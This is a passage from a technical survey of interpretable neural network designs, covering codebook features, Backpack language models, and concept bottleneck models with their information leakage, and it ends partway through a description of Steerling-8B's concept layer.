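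A network has to adapt to its codebook to work well with it. When Tamkin and colleagues froze a 24-layer language model and trained only the codebooks, it predicted 31% of next word pieces correctly, compared with 46% when they trained the model as well. A person who reads the codes is therefore inspecting the retrained network rather than the original.

### A task with known states

The researchers generated number sequences from an artificial machine so that they could check the codes against a known answer. The machine had 100 states, each of which led to ten others. They fed the sequences digit by digit to a small transformer, whose task was to continue them. Its feed-forward layers had 128 neurons each, too few for every state and each of the 686 combinations of a state with a following digit to have its own neuron.

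Many codes matched single states, such as one that fired on the 0 of state 40. When a state code fired, it correctly identified the state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron set to catch the same share of cases. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another in the last three feed-forward layers, the predictions shifted almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Replacing the codes in only one layer had much less effect.

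This is about as clean as such evidence gets, but it comes from a network whose performance was badly reduced. With one code per position on both attention heads and feed-forward blocks, only 64% of the transitions it generated were legal, compared with 97% for the original. Allowing 128 codes per position brought this back to 96% but made the message much longer to read. Using codebooks on the heads alone caused almost no loss in performance.

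Even here, some codes fired with no discernible pattern. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states usually had similar continuations. Grouping them this way makes sense for prediction, but someone who had labelled such a code "state 40" after seeing a few examples would have been wrong.

### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model of children's stories and a 24-layer, 410-million-parameter model of Wikipedia articles. With eight codes per attention head, the small model's accuracy on the next word piece fell from 59.3% to 57.9%, and the large model's fell from 50.5% to 46.7%. With codebooks, the large model was only as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, less than half its size. Text generation also slowed by about half, even with a fast search method.

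To find out what a code means, a person reads the passages where it fires and guesses at a common theme. The researchers found codes for months, for years beginning with 2 and for names starting with B. A code for fighting fired on the word *the* next to *quarrel* rather than on *quarrel* itself, perhaps because the network stores information at neighbouring positions. The researchers also wrote text-matching rules for a set of codes they had picked because they looked simple and interpretable. The codes matched these rules with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons, but picking them this way favours the codes. Most codes in one-layer models had a comprehensible meaning, but many in larger models did not, and the paper gives no count.

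There are also many codes to read. The 24-layer model has 16 heads per layer, each with its own codebook, and eight codes are active in each of the 384 codebooks. Someone inspecting all the attention outputs at one word piece would have to read 3,072 codes.

Steering the model requires far fewer codes. The researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half of a passage and kept those that seemed to track its topic. They then switched these codes on at every position while the model generated text.

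| Topic | Texts on the topic normally | One active code replaced per codebook | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The scoring was generous, since any text with the word *game* counted as being about video games. The one-code version also switched on 12 to 18 codes at once across different heads, so a topic in this model was not a single symbol. Still, the codes clearly affect the output, and the method needs no search for the right strength because a code is either on or off.

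### Codes that work without human concepts

A much smaller system makes it easier to see why so many codes are obscure. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two programs to play a guessing game. The answerer receives one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner has to report two of these attributes, such as colour and shape. The programs exchange single symbols over two rounds and are rewarded only for a correct report.

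| Symbols for questions and answers | Correct on objects from training | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4, answerer's memory erased each round | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. Both (14, 31) and (40, 1) meant a filled red triangle. Such a code cannot describe an object that was not in training.

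The programs did not use a separate symbol for each attribute and value, although three question symbols and twelve answer symbols were exactly enough to do so. The second answer had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol described different attributes in different tasks. Only the third setting led to something like words. One question symbol meant "shape" and another meant "colour", and the answer 1 meant "triangle" after the shape question and "blue" after the colour question.

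All three codes scored perfectly in training, so the reward did not favor the one that people can read. The researchers whose restrictions produced that code already knew that the world had three attributes with four values each, but nobody has a comparable list for the contents of Wikipedia.

### A fixed dictionary with changing weights

Backpack language models tie their invented vocabulary to real words. In the design by Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, every word piece has $k$ sense vectors, usually 16, which stay the same in every sentence. To predict what comes after position $i$, the model computes

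$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word piece at position $j$ and $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ is its weight in this context. Multiplying $o_i$ by a fixed matrix gives a score for each possible next word piece. Because everything after the weights is addition and multiplication by a fixed matrix, a person can multiply one sense vector by the same matrix and see which words it promotes. One sense of *science* promotes *fiction* and *denial*, another *replication* and *citation*. These are not dictionary senses, and Hewitt and colleagues describe them as aspects of a word that help prediction.

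An edit to a sense vector pushes predictions in the same direction wherever the word occurs. The researchers noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns promoted gendered pronouns. They measured bias by dividing the larger of the probabilities of *he* and *she* by the smaller, so 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 lowered the average from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the word vectors lowered the average only from 7.02 to 6.72. In another edit, they replaced the part of *MacBook* that pointed to *Apple* with *HP*, and the model went on to write about HP's laptops. They give sample texts for this edit but no success rate.

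But the weights $\alpha$ come from an ordinary transformer, which has 124 million of the largest model's 170 million parameters. A person can calculate exactly how much sense 10 of *nurse* added to the score for *she*, but the sense vectors do not explain why that sense had a high weight in this sentence and a low one in the next. That depends on the transformer's hidden vectors. Hewitt and colleagues write that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable and that they believe no architecture is.

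### Larger models

The 170-million-parameter Backpack matched a 124-million-parameter transformer, so the readable part came as extra parameters. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) compared models of equal size. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word piece a higher probability. At 350 million parameters, a transformer reached 18.0, the original Backpack 20.5, and their version, which also allows negative weights, 20.0. Most of the gap in their smaller models arose because the sense vectors used parameters that could have gone into more layers, while the addition rule itself contributed little to it. They say it is still unknown whether any of this carries over to models with billions of parameters.

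Converting an existing model might be cheaper than training a large Backpack from scratch. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried this with a 360-million-parameter language model, and its perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357. They then froze the model and added the weighted sum of senses to its last hidden vector, which kept the perplexity at 25. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) describes a similar compromise with discrete codes, each of which adds its vector to the hidden vectors of a whole chunk of text. Both designs provide switches for controlling the model, but the senses or codes are not a full interface because the ordinary hidden vectors still bypass them.

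Cruz and Aji argue that their senses allow more precise edits than raw hidden values, but their comparison supports this less than it appears to. Strengthening one sense of a word made suitable substitutes for that word more likely. Changing a single hidden value had 6.2 times the effect but disturbed the overall predictions 31 times as much. For changes this small, though, their measure of disturbance grows roughly with the square of the edit, so shrinking the hidden-value edit 6.2 times would cut its disturbance about 38 times, to slightly below that of the sense edit.

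Discrete symbols work in models with billions of parameters when they replace written reasoning rather than hidden vectors. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new symbols to language models and trained them to write a short string of these symbols before answering. During part of the training, the model could see a written solution while producing the symbols but not while answering, so anything useful in the solution had to pass through the symbols' positions. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 90.8% of a set of mathematics problems with an average of 144 tokens, compared with 92.6% and 1,671 tokens for the same model trained to reason in English.

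Shuffling the symbols lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the model before any of this training, so their order matters. One symbol became much more common than the rest, and the frequencies came to resemble those of words in a natural language, but Ramji and colleagues do not identify a concept for any symbol, so their meanings are unknown. The answer also depends directly on the question as well as on the symbols, so overwriting the symbols would not fully control the answer, as with Magoshi and colleagues' phoneme-first recogniser.

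A small vocabulary can also limit the benefit of improving other modules. In the robot-control models of *The Compression Gap* (2026), two image encoders of different quality led to similar success rates, 53.8% and 57.4%, when actions had to pass through a codebook of 1,000 entries. The difference between the encoders began to show with a larger codebook.

### Countable symbols and their meanings

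Discrete codes make some questions easy to answer. If everything passes through the codebook, the sequence of codes is a complete record of the information passed on, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out for representations of video. Researchers can count how often each code occurs and test whether clips with the same code have anything in common. They can also be sure when a code is off. With a continuous feature, a value of 0.52 could mean that the feature is weakly present or that its detection is uncertain, and even very small values can carry information, as they did for the speech decoder that read logarithms.

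None of this gives the code a name. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports how well codes learned from language models' hidden vectors matched labels that people had given the texts. Purity, roughly the share of a code's words that have the same label, averaged between 60% and 76%. Some codes were much purer. In film reviews, the word *entertainment* received one code in a negative review and another in a positive one, and these codes were 91% and 97% pure. But purity can be measured only against existing labels, so a code for something nobody thought to label would look like noise.

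A convincing example can also mislead. In Skianis and colleagues' model, a financial context changed the weight on the river sense of *bank* from −0.10 to −0.50, which suggests that negative weights rule out wrong meanings. If that were their main function, removing them should do the most harm after words with many meanings. But removing them did slightly more harm after words with one meaning than after words with many, and it did the most harm after tokens that are not words.

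*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to train reasoning codes together with a decoder that turns them back into readable text. This brings in human language from outside, as the CTC loss does for word pieces. The text may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the computation that produced the answer, because a decoder, like a probe, can recover something sensible from a code that the model uses for another purpose.

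## Named concepts as the interface, and the information that leaks past them

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its vocabulary before training, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a symbol means. They list the concepts, get people to label the training data with them, and train the model to predict the concepts first. Given a photograph of a bird, the model scores each concept on the list, such as *black wings* or *hooked bill*, and then predicts the species from the scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Earlier versions had been less accurate than end-to-end networks, and the researchers wanted to know whether modern networks could close the gap.

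### Three ways to train the two parts

A concept network $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores, and a label network $f$ turns the scores into a label:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Each training example consists of an image, its correct label and the correct value of every concept. In independent training, the label network learns from the correct concept values and does not receive the concept network's scores until both have finished training. In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the label network then learns from its scores, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

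$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept } j}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda = 0$, this is an end-to-end model. Only joint training lets an error in the label change the concept scores, so it rewards the concept network for putting anything that helps with the label into them.

### Correcting one concept

Suppose a model has to decide between two black birds, the red-winged blackbird and the common grackle. The photograph shows a red-winged blackbird in the shade, and the concept network misses its red shoulder. The label network multiplies each score by a weight for each species and adds up the results. (The numbers are invented.)

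| Concept | Score | Weight for blackbird | Weight for grackle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| Red shoulder | 0.10 | 4 | −3 |
| Yellow eye | 0.40 | −2 | 2 |

The blackbird's total is 1.5 and the grackle's is 2.4, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of 29% and 71%. A person notices the red shoulder and changes its score from 0.10 to 1, without having to know the species or retrain anything. The totals become 5.1 and −0.3, and the probability of the blackbird rises to 99.6%.

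In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the label network receives logits, the unbounded numbers that a model converts into scores between 0 and 1. No finite logit gives a score of exactly 1, so to correct a concept to "yes", the researchers set its logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data. For "no", they used the 5th percentile.

### What the first experiments found

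Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and about 36,000 knee x-rays, labeled with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The knee models graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the table gives the root mean square error of their grades.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
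| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| End-to-end | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Predicting through named concepts did not worsen performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by at least 2.4 percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the end-to-end model.

In another test, the researchers gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end model had a species error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. Many species share a concept such as *black wings*, so its training pictures had many different backgrounds, and the concept network depended less on any one of them.

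To simulate a person's corrections, the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the correct ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its label network was trained on correct values. But in a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, corrections slightly increased the error, because its scores matched the concepts less well.

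The bird results make the method look better than it is. Koh and colleagues set each species' attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. All birds of a species therefore share the same attributes, and correcting one attribute also gives the model information about the species. The experiments also involved no birdwatchers or radiologists, who would make some mistakes in their corrections.

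Corrections change one prediction at a time, but a readable interface also allows more lasting repairs. In 2018 Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues described a system for retinal disease, which Koh and colleagues cite as a forerunner. One network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and a second uses the map to make a diagnosis and recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. When the researchers moved to a different make of scanner, they retrained only the first network, on labelled scans from the new machine. The second network, unchanged, then made referral recommendations about as accurately as it had with the old scanner, because a tissue map means the same thing whichever machine the scan came from.

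### How 0.90 and 0.92 can name a species

Crows and ravens both have black wings. Suppose a concept network gives *black wings* a score of about 0.90 for crows and 0.92 for ravens, perhaps because ravens are larger and fill more of the picture. A person reads both scores as "yes". The label network can compute 200 × (score − 0.91), which is −2 for a crow and +2 for a raven, and convert the result into an 88% probability of the right species. The exact score therefore helps tell the two birds apart, even though knowing that their wings are black does not. This is called leakage, which means that information outside the concept's intended meaning passes through the interface.

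Logits make leakage easier because they magnify small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become logits of 4.6 and 6.9. Logarithms similarly magnified the tail of the distribution for the speech decoders.

Leakage also spoils corrections. Suppose the concept network gives a crow in bad light a score of 0.40 for *black wings*, and a person raises it to 0.95, meaning only that the wings are black. The label network then computes 200 × 0.04 = 8 and gives "raven" a probability close to 1.

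### Concepts that ought to be useless

Concept scores can leak information about the label even when the concept network is trained without it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a model that used only those values could do no better than guess. They trained the concept network first, froze it, and trained a label network on its scores. The label network was right 69% of the time.

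This happens because a classifier's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the scores differ between digits even when every answer is "no". In this experiment, the score for "is a 4" roughly followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

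Mahinpei and colleagues went further and used concepts with no meaning. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values, and each concept was a "yes" for every image on one side of its plane. The label was again odd or even, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
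| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

High accuracy with concept scores is therefore not evidence that the concepts are related to the label. Yes-or-no values can also leak information, because a long enough list of them can describe an image quite well even if nobody would recognise the concepts.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is left off the list. In another test, three independent properties were each present half the time, and the model had to predict whether at least two were present. It was given labels for only two of the properties. When those two agree, they determine the answer, but when they disagree, the answer depends on the third, so someone who knew only the two labeled values could be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time, because its scores for the two named properties also carried information about the third. Adding an extra,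 unnamed score did not reliably remove that information from the named ones.

Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest a use for leakage. If a label network does much better with scores than with yes-or-no values, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and an expert can look for what is missing.

### Rounding the scores

The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which makes 0.90 and 0.92 identical. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this works on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high with the unrounded scores but fell to about 50% after rounding, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

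However, rounding discards how certain the concept network was. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that training the two networks independently on these hard values also prevents them from adapting to each other. Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed two additions in 2022. Their model predicts the hard concepts one after another, so a "yes" for *black wings* can make *black tail* more likely, and a person's correction to one concept can change the others. It can also have a side channel, a set of unnamed hard values for information that is needed to predict the label but missing from the concept list.

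Predicting in sequence can recover a good deal of accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), a jointly trained model with hard concepts identified 65.0% of the birds and one with scores identified 70.8%, while the model that predicts in sequence identified 76.1%. The side channel is more doubtful because, as Koh and colleagues had already pointed out, it may also contain information about a concept, so nobody can cleanly correct that concept alone. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes a similar objection and adds that hard concepts can leak information through values irrelevant to the label, as the random planes did.

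### A bottleneck that restricts nothing

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Let $z_j$ be the number inside the network from which the model predicts concept $c_j$. Training rewards the model for putting everything needed to predict $c_j$ into $z_j$, but does not penalise it for including anything else. In the extreme case, $z_j$ could encode the entire picture and still predict $c_j$ perfectly.

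They express what is missing with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ordinary training makes $I(Z_j; C_j)$ large. A real bottleneck also requires

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$$

which means that, for someone who already knows the true value of the concept, $z_j$ reveals nothing more about the picture. Crows at 0.90 and ravens at 0.92 violate this condition, since both have black wings and the score still differs.

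Their remedy gives each yes-or-no concept two target values, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and penalises the squared distance between $z_j$ and its target. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A crow at 0.90 and a raven at 0.92 have logits of 2.20 and 2.44, a difference of 0.24 that the noise would mostly hide. Corrections also become simpler, because a person can enter "yes" as +3 instead of guessing a value from percentiles.

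To test the remedy, the researchers deliberately left some attributes off the concept list. They then measured how much $z$ reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. Shapes3D and MPI3D contain images that vary in known factors such as colour and position. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

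| Images | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary model | Label accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The Shapes3D row shows the problem most clearly. The model had to name an object's shape from concepts barely related to it, yet its accuracy was 100%. Accuracy dropped to 30% once the penalty had removed the leakage, but stayed at 100% under a weaker penalty that left leakage of 2.5%. An inspector who saw perfectly predicted concepts and perfect labels would have concluded that the concepts explained the answers, when most of the performance came from the leaked information.

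The remedy works much less well on real photographs. Leakage barely changed on CIFAR-10. It fell by more than a third on the birds and by half on AwA2, but it was already low there. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is hard when images vary a lot.

Their measurements also make models with hard concepts look worse than they are. Those models had about as much unlisted information in $z$ as ordinary ones, but they round before passing anything to the label network, and as expected they scored 30% on Shapes3D. On the birds, the advantage that Galliamov and colleagues found with the full list disappeared when fewer than half of the attribute groups were listed. Predicting hard concepts in sequence then gave 75.5% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary model.

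The penalty helped with corrections. After the researchers corrected several concepts, the penalised models improved, while ordinary models sometimes made more errors. A low or medium penalty worked better than the strongest one, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected.

Galliamov and colleagues add a related penalty to six kinds of concept model. They train the concepts to be informative about the label while penalising $I(X;C)$, the total information the concepts carry about the image. This penalty is less selective than Almudévar and colleagues' condition because it also penalises information that a concept is supposed to carry, so training has to balance it against informativeness about the label. On the birds, the accuracy of the jointly trained model with scores rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and a measure of impurities within individual concepts fell from 4.69 to 2.01. Correcting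 concepts steadily improved the penalised model's accuracy, whereas the unpenalised model's accuracy dipped partway through the corrections.

The paper describes class accuracy as uniformly higher, but its results on AwA2 are mixed. With hard, independently trained concepts, for example, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.3% with one version of the penalty and to 83.4% with the other. The reason the method works is also not entirely clear. The researchers estimated how much information the concepts carried about the images in three kinds of model. The penalty reduced this information as intended in two of them, but the concepts of the plain concept bottleneck model carried less of it than those of its penalised counterparts.

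In a control experiment, removing the most useful half of the concepts from the list raised the ordinary model's impurity from 4.69 to 16.29. Adding the penalty lowered it only to 13.26. The missing concepts increased leakage about four times as much as the penalty reduced it, so gaps in the vocabulary may matter more than the penalty.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. A list of concepts is complete if the image has nothing to add about the label for someone who knows the concepts:

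$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

Real lists rarely meet this condition. If the list for an animal classifier lacks *scales*, a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble with reptiles, however long it trains. Its designers can accept the errors or let the missing information through by another route.

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, let through information beyond the named concepts. Each concept has two vectors instead of a single score, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. A person corrects a concept by swapping one vector for the other, but the network computes both from the image, so the extra information remains after the swap. On the MPI3D dataset, Almudévar and colleagues found that one of these models removed 43% of the uncertainty about attributes outside the concept list, compared with 35% for an ordinary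 end-to-end network.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the leaked part, $R$, to supply the information about the label that the concepts lack, so that $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$. Localisation requires a concept's contribution to the label to stay in the component that a correction changes. To encourage both, the paper adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error after every listed concept is set to its correct value. The label network must then learn to use corrected concepts together with the leaked information.

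The main test used the bird data with only 22 of the 112 attributes. It compared a leaky model, which had 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concepts, with a strict, independently trained model that had only the concepts. The leaky model identified species with 73.3% accuracy and the strict one with 47.6%, although both predicted the concepts equally well. The leaky model's accuracy was also higher when averaged over different numbers of corrected concepts. Without the extra loss term, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

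Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in both label networks. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two strict models trained with different random seeds. Without the extra loss term, they shared only two. The paper concludes that it is unclear under which definition of interpretability the leaky model is worse.

This goes too far, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and a difference of almost 26 points in accuracy suggests that they often do. Someone reading the leaky model's 22 concepts cannot tell whether those concepts or the unnamed values determined a particular answer. But a strict bottleneck with a poor list of concepts is not much better. Its concepts fully account for its predictions, but more than half of those predictions are wrong.

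### Correcting only some of the concepts

The extra loss term prepares a model for someone who corrects every concept, but a birdwatcher might check only three out of fifty. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examines such partial corrections. It defines a set of corrections as harmful if making them raises the average label loss.

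They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harm. In the cases they construct, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept increases the average error by an arbitrarily large amount because the correction leaves the unnamed values unchanged. Suppose the concept network always misses a red shoulder in the shade, and one of the unnamed values indicates shade. In training, the label network never receives "red shoulder" together with "shade", so its output is undetermined when a person corrects the shoulder and creates that combination.

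The extra loss term trains the model with every concept corrected, but doesn't cover cases where only some are. Fifty concepts can be corrected in about a million billion different combinations, and the term covers one of them.

Correcting only some of the concepts can make a model's output worse, even without leakage. Suppose a model grades knees by adding its scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing. The correct scores are 1 and 2, but the model predicts 2 and 1, so the errors cancel and the total is still 3. If a radiologist corrects only the bone spur score, the total falls to 2 and the grade is wrong until the narrowing score is corrected too.

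To measure how common such harm is, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and trained models that had unnamed values alongside the concepts. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 increased the average loss by 0.0198. When training included the loss term for full correction, the average loss fell by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Harm was more common when the chosen attributes explained less about the species.

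Their remedy is a further loss term that penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. It lowered the share of correction orders in which the error rises at some point to 51.4%, and cut the average largest increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The typical harm is slight, but these increases are averages over many pictures, and a correction that helps on average can still make the answer wrong for an individual bird.

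### When to trust a correction, and what a complete list costs

A correction is most trustworthy when the label network receives only yes-or-no concept values. If the network receives anything more, its training should have included corrected concepts, including cases where only some were corrected. Either way, a test on held-out images should confirm that correcting those particular concepts lowers the error, because accurate concepts do not guarantee it. Checking for leakage directly is harder, since Almudévar and colleagues' measure requires labels for the attributes missing from the concept list.

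The strict option has a serious drawback if the list of concepts is short. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 and the AwA2 animal attributes from 85 to 9.

| Label accuracy | Birds, 112 | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the correct concept values | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
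| Hard concepts only | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| End-to-end model | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

With full lists, hard concepts are almost as accurate as the end-to-end model. With short ones, they are 17 points less accurate on the birds and 24 points less accurate on the animals. Nine attributes are too few to tell 50 animals apart, so even a classifier given the correct values reaches only 76.2%. For the birds, however, a classifier given the 22 correct values would reach 84.9%, so most of the errors come from mispredicted concepts. These mistakes do less damage with a long list because many of its attributes overlap, and a correct *belly colour* can partly make up for a wrong *breast colour*.

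Adding unnamed values recovers the accuracy but can make the concepts irrelevant. When Marcou and colleagues added 500 of them without training the model for corrections, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. Their own design learns which unnamed values tend to vary with each concept, so correcting a concept also shifts those values. This addresses the problem of the red shoulder in the shade. With 22 attributes, their model identified 68.2% of the birds, and correcting all 22 raised this to more than 90%. The correct concept values alone can't achieve that accuracy, so the unnamed values still account for part of the answer.

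The remaining option is a longer list of concepts, which requires more labelling. The original bird dataset has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels. A complete list is easiest to get where experts already use the concepts to define the category being predicted. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts when they grade arthritis, and Koh and colleagues' sequential model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match an end-to-end model trained on all of them.

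## Language models with a layer of named concepts

A general language model has to continue text on any subject, so nobody can list in advance every concept it will need. Earlier researchers often avoided this problem by choosing a small task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) mentions a text model whose concepts for news articles were categories such as world, sport and business. Concept bottleneck generative models, which Aya Ismail and others introduced in 2024, instead pass unnamed values alongside the named concepts, with a training penalty for overlap between the two. Versions for proteins and single cells followed.

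Steerling-8B applies the same idea to a general language model with eight billion parameters. The company Guide Labs released its weights in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues described it in full in August. The model has 33,732 named concepts, called "known", and 101,196 unnamed ones, called "unknown". It writes by filling in a block of 64 blanks, starting with the one it predicts with the most confidence, whereas most language models write one word piece after another. The concept layer does not depend on this method, and Guide Labs has also built it into models that write from left to right.

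### A library of concepts from automatic tags

Guide Labs produced the list of concepts almost entirely by machine. The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags, such as *shiny-mechanics* for a passage about Pokémon. A clustering program sorted the resulting 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups, so that *missing pet* and *missing dog* would end up together. Mistral Small rated how well each group's tags belonged together, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 groups. The model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, to which the researchers added about 126 labels for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment.

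To label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks, they trained a much smaller model on these results. Mistral Small rated the smaller model's labels on new chunks from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the concept is weakly present and 3 moderately present. The average was 2.94, so many of the labels that Steerling learned from describe something only loosely present in the text. People who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

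A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift,

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

which compares how often word $w$ occurs in chunks with concept $c$ and in all chunks. Nine people saw only these words, wrote their own name for the concept and rated how recognisable it was. They found a clear concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts.

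| Name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Written by Mistral Small | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Borrowed from a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Borrowed from a nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

The machine-written names are evidently good, at least for this sample of 0.1% of the library. But the raters compared them with words from the training text, not with anything inside Steerling, so a name can fit the chunks labeled with a concept even if the model's own number for that concept measures something else.

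### Splitting the last hidden state

Steerling's transformer has 32 layers. Let $h$ be the hidden vector that leaves the last of them. In an ordinary model, the output layer multiplies $h$ by a vector $W_y$ for every word piece $y$ in the vocabulary, and the result is that word piece's score. Steerling first splits $h$ into parts. Two small networks read $h$ and give each concept an activation between 0 and 1, written $k_i$ for known concepts and $u_j$ for unknown ones. Each concept also has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The parts are

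$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the residual, and the score of word piece $y$ is

$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

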